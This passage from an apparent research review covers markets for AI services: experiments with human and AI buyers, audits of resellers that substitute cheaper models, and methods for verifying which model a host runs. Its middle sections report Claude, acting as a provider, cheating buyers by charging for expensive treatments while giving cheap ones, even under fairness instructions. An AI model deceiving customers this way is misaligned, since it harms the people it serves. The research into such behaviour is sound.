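How easily anyone can learn the true quality probably matters just as much. Only Yang and colleagues allow for buyers that fail to notice they were misled, and their penalty stops working when too few notice. Warranties have the same weakness. Unlike a rating, a stake can deter a seller that never expects to meet the buyer again, but somebody still has to recognise the false claim and challenge it.

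## Experiments with people who buy from or through AI systems

Simulated buyers often failed to use the ratings and prices they were given. People might do better or fail in other ways. Researchers have tested people who choose among AI systems or deal with AI providers, and have let AI agents bargain for people over real goods.

### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 yes-or-no problems each: ten skin images that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. Participants could answer each problem themselves or pass it to one of ten AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and earned £0.10 if it was.

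The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time and poor ones only 15%, which is far worse than guessing. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems were poor, and people saw different amounts of information about them:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% for each system. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, and participants knew this.
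- With full disclosure, they saw the score and the quality of the system's training data, which was enough to identify every good system. The researchers tested this only where 90% of systems were poor.

A low score always meant a poor system, so people could improve their chances by ignoring any system with a low score. The first two success rates in the table follow from the experiment's settings. The share of delegated problems covers both people who got no disclosure and people who got partial disclosure.

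| Share of poor systems | Success rate, system picked at random | Success rate, system with a high score | Problems people delegated | Extra correct answers in ten from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure helped in all but the worst market, without changing how often people delegated. In the market with 60% poor systems, delegating should have been worthwhile on average only with the scores, but people who saw them delegated about as often as people who did not. Those who saw the scores benefited because they picked better systems when they delegated.

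Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have found the scores harder to interpret when most systems were poor. But the scores could not have helped much in that market, which explains much of the weak result. People delegated only a third of their problems, and three of the four systems with high scores were still poor. Even if people had always picked a system with a high score, they would have gained only about 0.4 correct answers in ten.

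People who saw no disclosure learned little from experience. Someone who delegated ten problems would get about seven correct answers in the best market and two in the worst, so the difference should have been easy to notice. Yet their estimates of how many systems were poor barely improved. They overestimated the number in the best market and underestimated it in the other two. They changed how much they delegated in the right direction, but by much too little.

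Full disclosure raised earnings by about three correct answers in ten, but people still delegated only 58% of the problems. They could have delegated every problem with a 90% success rate, and solving the other 42% themselves left them with about five fewer correct answers out of 30. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI could all explain this, but the experiment did not measure them.

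The pool of systems changed after every problem, so nobody could go back to a good system or avoid a bad one. People could learn only about the market as a whole. They paid no fee to use a system and gave up only the chance to answer the problem themselves. They also knew exactly how often a poor system had a high score, whereas buyers of real AI services rarely know how misleading a benchmark score is.

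### People who face an AI provider

Erlei ran the one-round credence goods game with human players as well as AI ones, with about 300 people in each role. Without rules against cheating, 66% of buyers bought from a human provider. Most providers were honest even though cheating paid better, but about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer.

Far fewer people bought when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human providers with instructions to maximise its owner's income (44% to 50%, depending on what data Claude was given about earlier markets). Claude gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Four buyers together earned 7.4 on average with human providers and between −0.8 and 3.6 with Claude, compared with the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

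Making providers liable for solving the customer's problem removed the difference in trust between human and non-human providers. With liability, 77% to 78% of people bought, whichever type of provider they faced.

One result does not fit well with the theory that equal profit margins signal honesty. When buyers could verify the treatment, a version of Claude that had seen 300 purchases from the human market charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, a margin of 2 on each. About 67% of people bought from this version, as many as bought from human providers. Unlike most human providers, it was dishonest even when it had no reason to cheat, and gave all of these buyers the cheap treatment.

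### Hidden and visible instructions

In a further experiment, human providers could let Claude set their prices and choose treatments. In one version, Claude's goal was always to maximise the provider's income. In the other, providers could choose its goal. Most providers delegated in both versions, and more did when they could choose the goal. The most popular goals were the provider's own income and the joint income of provider and buyer, while about 20% chose fairness.

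Erlei then showed these offers to 610 human buyers. All could see which providers had delegated, but only some could see the agents' goals. The table shows the results when there were no rules against cheating.

| Goal of the agents | Could buyers see it? | Buyers who bought | Buyer's average income | Provider's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the provider's income | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
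| Always the provider's income | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by the provider | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by the provider | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

When providers chose the agents' goals and buyers could not see them, 53% of buyers went to a self-interested agent and 20% to one that maximised joint income. When buyers could see the goals, 11% went to a self-interested agent and 58% to one that maximised joint income.

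Price probably explains why self-interested agents did so well when their goals were hidden. They charged 3 and 5 for the two treatments, while the other agents charged 4 and 8. But a self-interested agent always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, the price of the expensive one, so buyers gained nothing on average. An agent that maximised joint income treated buyers honestly, so they gained 4 on average despite its higher prices. Buyers who went by price therefore chose the worse offer, and they mostly stopped when they could see the agents' goals.

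Human providers who had not delegated also attracted more buyers when buyers could see that every agent was self-interested, and their share rose from 20% to 53%. But when providers could choose their agents' goals, those who had not delegated lost buyers to agents with visible goals that took the customer into account. Buyers seem to have cared more about the provider's goals than about whether the provider was a person.

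### Why a visible goal can be a commitment

A human provider who promises to be honest can still cheat after the customer has agreed to the price. An AI agent already has its instructions when the customer arrives. If those instructions call for honesty and the provider can't change them, the agent will treat the customer honestly even when the provider would earn more from cheating. A customer who sees the instructions can therefore rely on them more than on a promise.

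Disclosing the instructions works only if they are the ones in use, which the researchers guaranteed in the experiment. Erlei argues that disclosure in an open market would need rules to back it up.

The model also has to do what the instructions imply. In the AI-only version of the game, Claude had instructions to care only about fairness, but when treatment was verifiable it still intended to give the cheap treatment to about half the customers with big problems, so a buyer who had read the genuine instructions could still have received the wrong treatment.

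The providers did not know that buyers might see the goals, so disclosure did not influence their choices. Disclosure would give more of them a commercial reason to choose the joint-income goal. In the table, providers earned the most when every agent was self-interested and buyers couldn't see this, so providers would have a reason to choose self-interest if goals stayed hidden.

### When people cannot judge their own agent

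A person who lets an agent do the buying may get bad goods, or the agent may be bad at buying. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, an agent can get a low price for a broken bicycle or overpay for one that works.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied people buying and selling through AI agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking the employees for approval.

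Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus run, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They did not know which run's deals would be carried out until they had completed a survey.

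Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences use only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trading partners.

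In the survey, people showed little sign of having noticed. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Opus's deals scored slightly higher for satisfaction, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

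With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a modest majority being able to tell the difference. The participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, an advantage most customers would lack. Someone who sees only one agent's deals has no direct way to know what a better agent would have achieved, so bargaining by an agent is itself a credence good.

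Some people told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not close the gap. It had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic notes that these results are somewhat at odds with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

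The experiment provides much less evidence on whether a stronger agent would avoid bad goods. The sellers were colleagues who would hand over the items in person, so they had little reason to lie. A good price also does not guarantee a useful purchase. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, a registered plan for a randomised trial, addresses the question of avoiding bad goods more directly. Shoppers will choose among second-hand listings with or without AI help, and the researchers will test whether the help makes them respond to the listings' features more like experts do.

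### Human buyers and staked warranties

Staked warranties depend on buyers favouring warranted offers and challenging false ones. The agent-only simulation gave little evidence that AI buyers do either. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested warranties with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They report that agents deceived buyers and that staked claims limited the deception.

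It is unclear how sophisticated those sellers were. Lei and colleagues describe them as language models, but *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), apparently an earlier draft about the same experiment, describes seven programs with fixed strategies. One was always honest, one always cheated, and another was honest for two rounds and then cheated until it made a sale. An experiment with such programs can test how people respond to a warranty, but not how a seller that plans ahead would try to get around one.

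In the draft's experiment, each person played seven rounds and could buy up to three of seven products per round. Sellers advertised everything as high quality and could change their brand name for free to escape bad ratings. Half the buyers were in a market with ratings only, and the other half were in one where sellers could add a warranty and charge 12 instead of 10.

| Product advertised as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
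|---|---|---|
| High quality, no warranty | 4 | 4 |
| High quality, with warranty | 6 | 2 |
| Low quality, no warranty | 8 | −4 |
| Low quality, with warranty, after a challenge | 2 | 2, minus a small fee |

A warranty thus works like insurance, because the buyer gains about 2 whether the product is good or bad. An unwarranted product is the better choice only if the buyer thinks it has more than a 75% chance of being good.

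People favoured warranties. A warranted product sold about 0.31 more units per round than an unwarranted one in the same market, and it made its first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier. Part of this gap arose because unwarranted products did worse than similar products in the ratings-only market. Compared with products in that market, a warranted product sold only about 0.12 more units per round and made its first sale about 1.8 rounds earlier.

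The draft concludes that a warranty is nearly twice as effective as a rating, but it compares having a warranty with a one-unit change in ratings, so the ratio depends on how the researchers measured ratings. It also reports that false claims fell, but gives no statistical test of the drop.

Buyers were worse off with warranties than without them. Warranted products cost 20% more and people had the same budget, so total sales were 11.4% lower. Some people also challenged true claims, hoping to win the seller's stake, and lost the fee. A lower price for warranted products might have changed this result, but the experiment did not test one. Challenges were unusually easy to settle because the software knew each product's true quality.

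### What carries over to automated markets

Human goodwill probably carries over worst when AI agents do the trading. About two thirds of people bought from strangers who could have cheated them, and most of those strangers were honest. When Claude played both sides of the same game, it never bought unless providers were liable. A marketplace that works reasonably well because most sellers are decent could get worse quickly if those sellers hand their decisions to agents that only maximise income. Liability is a safer basis for an automated market than goodwill, since both people and AI buyers responded to it.

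Disclosure might work better with agents than with people. An agent can discard every system with a low score, count how many remain and compare their expected success rate with its own. It can also keep exact records of thousands of purchases, whereas people misjudged the market even after 30. But the agent needs a rule for using those records. Erlei and Meub's AI buyers could see their own past results and still bought at prices that were too high.

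Whether agents would share people's reluctance to delegate is harder to predict. A purchasing program has no pride in its own work, so it might use a good outside service whenever it calculates that doing so is better. But a language model that overrates its own answers could do too much of the work itself, much as people did with full disclosure.

In the disclosure experiment, some people delegated too much and others too little, so a poor provider could not rely on all of them to make the same mistake. Thousands of copies of one purchasing agent, however, might all misread a score in the same way. A provider that discovered this could redesign its service to earn the score and sell to every copy. The simulated systems in the experiment could not respond to buyers, so the measured benefit of partial disclosure does not account for this kind of gaming.

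The price differences in Anthropic's experiment should carry over more directly, because AI agents already did all the bargaining. They may not be as large in a market for AI services, however, because many of those services have fixed prices, which leave little room for negotiation. A better buying agent's advantage would then have to come from choosing better providers, a skill that Anthropic's experiment did not measure.

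## Audits of AI services on sale and methods for checking the model

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the quality of each service themselves. They have to measure the quality of services on sale, usually by buying answers and comparing them with answers from a source they trust. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found large differences between services sold under the same model name. The audits give weaker evidence about which model a provider ran, and very little about why.

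### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI, Google and other developers do not sell access to their models in every country, and some buyers find the official prices too high. Unofficial resellers meet the resulting demand, usually without disclosing where they get their access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, audited this trade in *Real Money, Fake Models*, published in March 2026 and since revised.

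The team began with 2,113 papers with released code from two AI conferences held in 2024. The code for 92 of these papers called a commercial model, and 21 of the 92 did so through an unofficial reseller. The team searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, found more projects and more resellers, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. This produced 17 resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of the revision. The method finds resellers that academics use, so it may miss other parts of the market.

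The team tested three of the 17 resellers, chosen for their popularity and range of models, and called them A, E and H. It bought access to eight models from each, 24 services in all, and put the same questions to the developers' own services. It tested all eight models on problems from a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and three of them also on questions from a medical licensing exam (MedQA) and on legal reasoning (LegalBench). The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each reseller's accuracy fell below that of the developers' services.

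| Reseller | Mathematics and science | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| E | 2.6 | 15.7 |
| H | 6.5 | 14.8 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for most of the medical and legal gaps. It answered 83.8% of the medical questions correctly when the team bought access from Google, but about 37% when the team bought it from any of the three resellers. The largest gap was 47.2 percentage points, more than half of the model's score through Google.

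The team used LLMmap to check which model was answering. This program sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 services, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

| Model sold | Closest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
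| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning | A, H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A, E |

Chance does not explain so many failures. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly failed honest services 3% of the time, which would produce fewer than one failure among 24 on average. But the trial included only three honest services, and LLMmap may be less reliable when it has to name the substitute. Services sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. When the team ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, it solved 3% of the same problems, so a nine-billion-parameter model probably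 did not produce the services' answers. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or LLMmap may have picked the wrong match.

Services also often passed the identity test despite low accuracy. All three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash that did badly on medicine passed it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, but they could not confirm this.

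Across the 24 services, a higher price relative to the developer's did not predict better accuracy. Reseller A charged OpenAI's own price for its doubtful GPT-5 and about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for a model sold as GPT-4o mini that resembled Qwen2.5-7B. The team concludes that price is not even a weak sign of quality, but 24 services from three resellers are too few to rule out a modest link.

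### What a failed identity test shows about intent

A failed test is evidence that the answers resemble another model's more than those of the model on sale. It does not show who made the switch, or whether anyone meant to deceive. Of the 17 resellers, 11 ran on open-source software built for pooling and reselling access, so a reseller may buy from another reseller and be deceived itself. An overloaded service may also send requests to whatever model is available. In four of the 11 failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one sold, which a reseller trying to cut costs would be unlikely to choose.

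Zhang and colleagues call some of the cases "deceptive model claims", meaning that the evidence does not match the advertised model. They say that this mismatch does not establish the operator's intent. The customer's loss is the same whether or not the operator meant to deceive. The 45.83% figure covers three resellers at the end of 2025, and the team does not extend it to the other 14.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found a similar spread among ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through one account. They trained a classifier on answers from the developers' own services and asked each gateway 55 questions, five times each. The classifier attributed 97% of official GPT-5 answers to GPT-5, compared with 13% to 97% of answers from the nine gateways that sold the model. Changes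 a gateway makes to requests or settings could also prevent the classifier from recognising genuine GPT-5 answers, so the share it fails to recognise does not measure how often a gateway used another model.

Price was slightly more informative here. Four gateways charged roughly three to five times as much as OpenAI to run the questions on GPT-4o, and the classifier recognised at least 86% of their answers. Among the six that charged about the official price, the share ranged from 47% to 93%. Buyers who paid more seem to have avoided the worst gateways, although a buyer who knew which gateway to choose could have done as well at the official price. One gateway also billed 63% more than its published prices and token counts implied.

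### Hosts of the same open-weight model

Anyone may run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so hosts have less to hide, but quality still varies. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent standard test questions to competing hosts of six such models. The table shows their results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with prices per million tokens.

| Test | Range across hosts | Cheapest host ($0.21) | Worst host ($1.27) |
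|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56–96% | 96% | 56% |
| Writing code | 63–84% | 84% | 63% |
| General knowledge | 78–84% | 81% | 78% |

The same host came last on all three tests while charging six times as much as the cheapest host. It scored only slightly worse than the others on general knowledge, so a buyer that tested only that would have missed the problem. With 150 mathematics questions per host, chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points, but it cannot explain a gap of 40.

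Most hosts were much closer together. For example, eight hosts of DeepSeek V3.1 all scored between 94% and 96% in mathematics. Across all the comparisons, price had almost no correlation with accuracy (a median of +0.05), but hosts that charged more were faster in every one of 21 comparisons. The cheapest host fell more than five points behind the most accurate in 28% of cases, and the most expensive host did so in 17%.

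He and colleagues do not try to explain the differences, and several explanations involve no dishonesty. A host may compress the model, which it can do openly. Hosts also differ in how they group requests for processing, in their low-level software and in the settings that control how randomly the model picks each word. Any of these can contain bugs. Testers can also make mistakes. In an early run, the team set the limit on answer length too low, which cut off the reasoning and made a strong model look badly degraded.

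Hosts can be equally accurate and still sell different services. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of Chinese open-weight models in late 2025. Listed prices for many models stayed close to the developer's own, but speed, error handling and the length of text a host would accept varied much more. A planner with a 200-page contract can't use a host that accepts only 50 pages, however good the model is. The study did not measure the quality of answers, and the team works for a company that measures hosts and routes requests between them, so it has an interest in showing that hosts differ.

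### Developers who test their own hosts

Some developers of open-weight models have begun to check the hosts that run them, because customers blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a test after finding that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says the company wants customers to choose hosts on performance as well as cost and speed. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the test, which sends a host a set of Moonshot's prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those of the official service.

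Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a significant portion of customers' complaints about low scores came from wrong settings for the randomness of the output. The company fixed those settings in its own service, then compared other hosts with it and found "widespread" differences. An expanded set of six checks covers settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

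A host could also install serving software in good faith and still deliver worse results than the model's developer. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, a program for running language models. The goal was to match the service run by Moonshot, Kimi K2's developer, which had made thousands of tool calls with no formatting errors.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, which gives it a reason to publish results that make them look bad. But anyone can rerun the published checks. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and helps the makers of serving software fix faults. If most faults are accidental, this help probably does more for customers than exposing individual hosts.

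### How a black-box test works

A buyer who wants to know which model is answering usually sees only the questions and answers. A black-box test, which relies on nothing else, is used to check whether the claimed model could plausibly have produced a sample of those answers.

The auditor first needs a trusted source of answers. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run a copy. For a proprietary one, the developer's own service can play this role when the auditor is checking a reseller. Because a model gives different answers to the same question, the auditor collects many from each side and calculates how far apart the two samples are. One widely used test, Model Equality Testing, scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

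average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

The result is close to zero if both samples came from the same model, but it is rarely exactly zero. To see how large it gets by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the random ones, the service fails. An honest provider that runs the model exactly as the auditor does then has a 5% chance of failing, which is the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the chance that a provider using a substitute model fails, and it depends on the substitute and the number of answers.

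A test with a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose an auditor tests 100 hosts, ten of which use a substitute model, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The auditor would catch eight of the ten but fail four or five honest hosts, so more than a third of the failures would be mistakes. An honest host tested monthly would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year.

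### Why it is hard to detect a substitute that gives a tenth of the answers

A substitute model is harder to detect if the provider uses it for only some requests. Suppose the claimed model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the substitute does so 30% of the time. If the substitute answers every request, the share of "yes" answers falls to 30%, and an auditor needs only 16 answers to detect the change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the substitute answers one request in ten, the share falls only to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%, and the auditor needs about 1,660 answers to detect the change with the same error rates.

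Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many answers, because random variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The same rule applies to the similarity score above, whose expected value falls to a hundredth of its full-substitution level when a tenth of the answers come from a substitute. If 1% of the answers came from a substitute, the auditor would need about 10,000 times as many answers as for full substitution. The provider's savings fall only in proportion to the substitution rate, so replacing a tenth of the answers keeps a tenth of the savings and makes the provider far harder to catch.

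The auditor does much better if individual answers can reveal the substitute. Suppose 0.5% of the claimed model's answers and 30% of the substitute's are very unlike what the claimed model usually writes. Among 200 answers, an honest provider would produce one such answer on average, and a provider that uses the substitute for a tenth of its answers would produce about seven. An auditor that fails any provider with four or more would detect about 91% of providers that substitute a tenth of their answers and wrongly fail about 2% of honest ones.

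### The limits of earlier tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main methods for identifying a model on models whose identity they knew. The simplest method, asking the model what it is, worked poorly. Models typically named their family and developer but not their size or level of compression, and a provider can instruct a model to give a false name.

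Compressed copies were the hardest to recognise. Classifiers trained to tell the text of four models from that of their compressed versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on models from different families. Benchmark scores did not separate compressed copies from the originals either. Llama 3 70B scored 88.4% in school mathematics and its compressed copy 87.5%, and on graduate-level science the copy scored higher.

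Model Equality Testing detected compressed copies of some larger models when the copies gave all the answers. When the copies gave only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Comparing answers exactly can also fail honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with the models set to pick the most likely token every time, which should make answers repeatable. None of the services exactly reproduced the answers from the team's own copy of the model. All of them would have failed an exact comparison, although differences in software and hardware are enough to cause such mismatches.

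The best signal came from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, which are sensitive to small changes in the model. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and a provider can stop publishing the probabilities. The team concluded that no software method available at the time was reliable against a determined provider.

Some of these failures may matter little to a buyer. If a compressed copy is hard to detect because its answers are as good, the buyer loses little except a possible discount. But a substitute that scores about as well on the test may do worse if the buyer's tasks are harder. In the reseller audit, Qwen2.5-7B came within two points of GPT-4o mini on the science questions but solved only 3% of the competition problems, while GPT-4o mini solved 14%.

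### Finding a few odd answers among 200

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October a test designed for partial substitution. It follows the logic of counting odd answers. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer it has bought and records how improbable, or "surprising", the model finds each token. It then calculates

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation,

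so an answer with a z above 3 is one that the claimed model would very rarely write.

Honest hosts can also produce surprising text, for instance by running the model with more randomness. Such a setting shifts all the answers together, while a partial substitute makes a few of them stand out. The test therefore finds the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers above 3. To set the limit, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and chose a count that an honest host would exceed at most 5% of the time under any of them. In one set-up, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

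The team classed 26 hosts as honest, based on their documentation and a short check of their settings, and the test's false-alarm rate on these hosts was never above 6.9%. The team then replaced a tenth of the answers with answers from substitutes. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median was 99%. Two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, caught none when the team adjusted them to tolerate the same legitimate settings.

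The next table gives detection rates for a host that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests of the kind an ordinary user might send.

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
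| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test misses the case in the last row, even with twice as many requests. The bottom two rows show the same model on different hosts, so how a host runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks. A previous version of the same size probably saves the provider less than a smaller model would, which limits the harm.

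One audit costs less than 16 cents in purchased answers, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor. It works only for open-weight models, since the auditor has to run the claimed model. A failed audit doesn't always mean that the host substituted another model. One host failed 79% to 99% of audits because it openly adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, to every request.

### Watching which tools a model picks

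Hidden system prompts are common. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared token counts for 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official request format, in some cases because the provider had added instructions. These instructions change the wording of answers without changing the model, so an honest provider can fail a text-based test of which model it runs. Many services also return only a structured tool call when an agent uses a tool, which leaves little text to test.

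One test examines which tool a model chooses when several do the same job. The auditor offers the model equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and makes a neutral request. Models differ in which tools they tend to choose, and these habits seem to come from training. The auditor repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, for 1,000 requests in all, and compares how often the service and the trusted source chose each tool.

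The test distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models and never failed a model compared with itself. The researchers then ran five genuine models with three system prompts each. Their test wrongly failed 1 of the 15 combinations (7%), while Model Equality Testing failed 10 (67%) and another text-based test failed 8 (53%). Fifteen combinations are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the gap is wide. Model Equality Testing failed three of the five models when the system prompt was just a single blank space.

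Wang and colleagues also tested nine hosts on OpenRouter. Seven passed under their method and one passed under Model Equality Testing. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. Model Equality Testing had earlier flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services, some of which may have come from honest providers using unusual settings.

This test also works for proprietary models because the trusted source can be a developer's own service. All nine OpenAI models that the team bought through OpenRouter passed. The test is less reliable when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the answers. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, the test detected it at a substitution rate of 60% but not at 50%. A provider that replaced a tenth of the answers would almost certainly pass. API-TAIL could catch many such providers, but only if they sell an open-weight model.

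A provider that recognises a black-box test can use the genuine model until the test ends, so auditors need private questions that change often. Even then, a pass means only that the auditor found no sign of substitution in that sample.

### Evidence that needs the provider's help

Providers that want buyers to trust them can supply stronger evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a watermark for the short summaries of reasoning that some services show next to an answer. A trusted auditor secretly assigns each model a set of words, and an add-on trained for that model makes it use them slightly more often in its summaries. With the secret key, the auditor can check from a summary alone which model wrote it. The watermark certifies only the summary, so it would not reveal whether a different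 model wrote the answer.

Hardware attestation covers the whole computation. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter or inspect. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software and model files inside and signs it with a key the manufacturer vouches for. The buyer compares this fingerprint with that of the model it ordered. The buyer's connection must end inside the sealed area. Otherwise, the provider could show a valid signature from one machine and answer from another.

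In 2025 Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed system slowed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, the sealed system produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start answering. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Busy providers would mostly care about the 2.9% loss, which is small enough that they could pass the added cost on to customers. The measurement does not cover the largest models, which run on many processors at once.

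The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and whoever publishes the correct fingerprint. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of an open-weight model from the public files, but only the developer of a proprietary model can confirm which fingerprint belongs to which product. The provider's software also has to be open to inspection, since a matching fingerprint only shows that the software hasn't changed, not what it does. The main obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer all this.

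Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from the buyer's input. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the parameters or repeating the computation. Somebody still has to vouch that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. A proof also covers only the steps written into it, so the provider can still change the system prompt or the random choice of tokens if the proof leaves them out.

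These proofs require a lot of computation because a language model performs billions of calculations for each token, and each proof has to account for all of them. Cai and colleagues judged the overhead substantial for large models and considered sealed hardware more practical. Proofs may be more practical in disputes, if a provider could commit to its model in advance and prove a single answer only when a customer challenges it.

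### The right model can still give a wrong answer

None of these methods checks whether the answer is correct. The genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, bought from Google, got about one medical question in six wrong, and an attestation would have certified those wrong answers too. The agent that confused the parties to an indemnity would also have passed if its card had named the small model it used. An agent's quality also depends on its instructions, the documents it looks up and any suppliers it hires, and proof of which model it uses covers none of these unless they run inside the same sealed system.

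Proof of which model a service runs is most useful to a buyer that already knows how well that model does the kind of work the buyer needs. Attestation would tie a test result to the model that was tested, which the version label on an agent card does not do.

A buyer can also measure results without checking which model produced them, as with known-answer tasks. He and colleagues tried a rule that sends requests to the cheapest host that is available more than 90% of the time and has measured accuracy within five points of the best. The rule cost less than half as much as always using the most expensive host and was slightly more accurate (94% against 92%). When the team repeated its measurements later, the chosen host was still good enough in all nine cases it could compare. With a two-point margin, it was no longer good enough in two of the nine.

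The measurements need regular updating. The best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases over 13 days and then in 2 of 18 over 30 days, mostly because hosts became unavailable, recovered or left the market. In one case, a host's accuracy fell while its price stayed the same.

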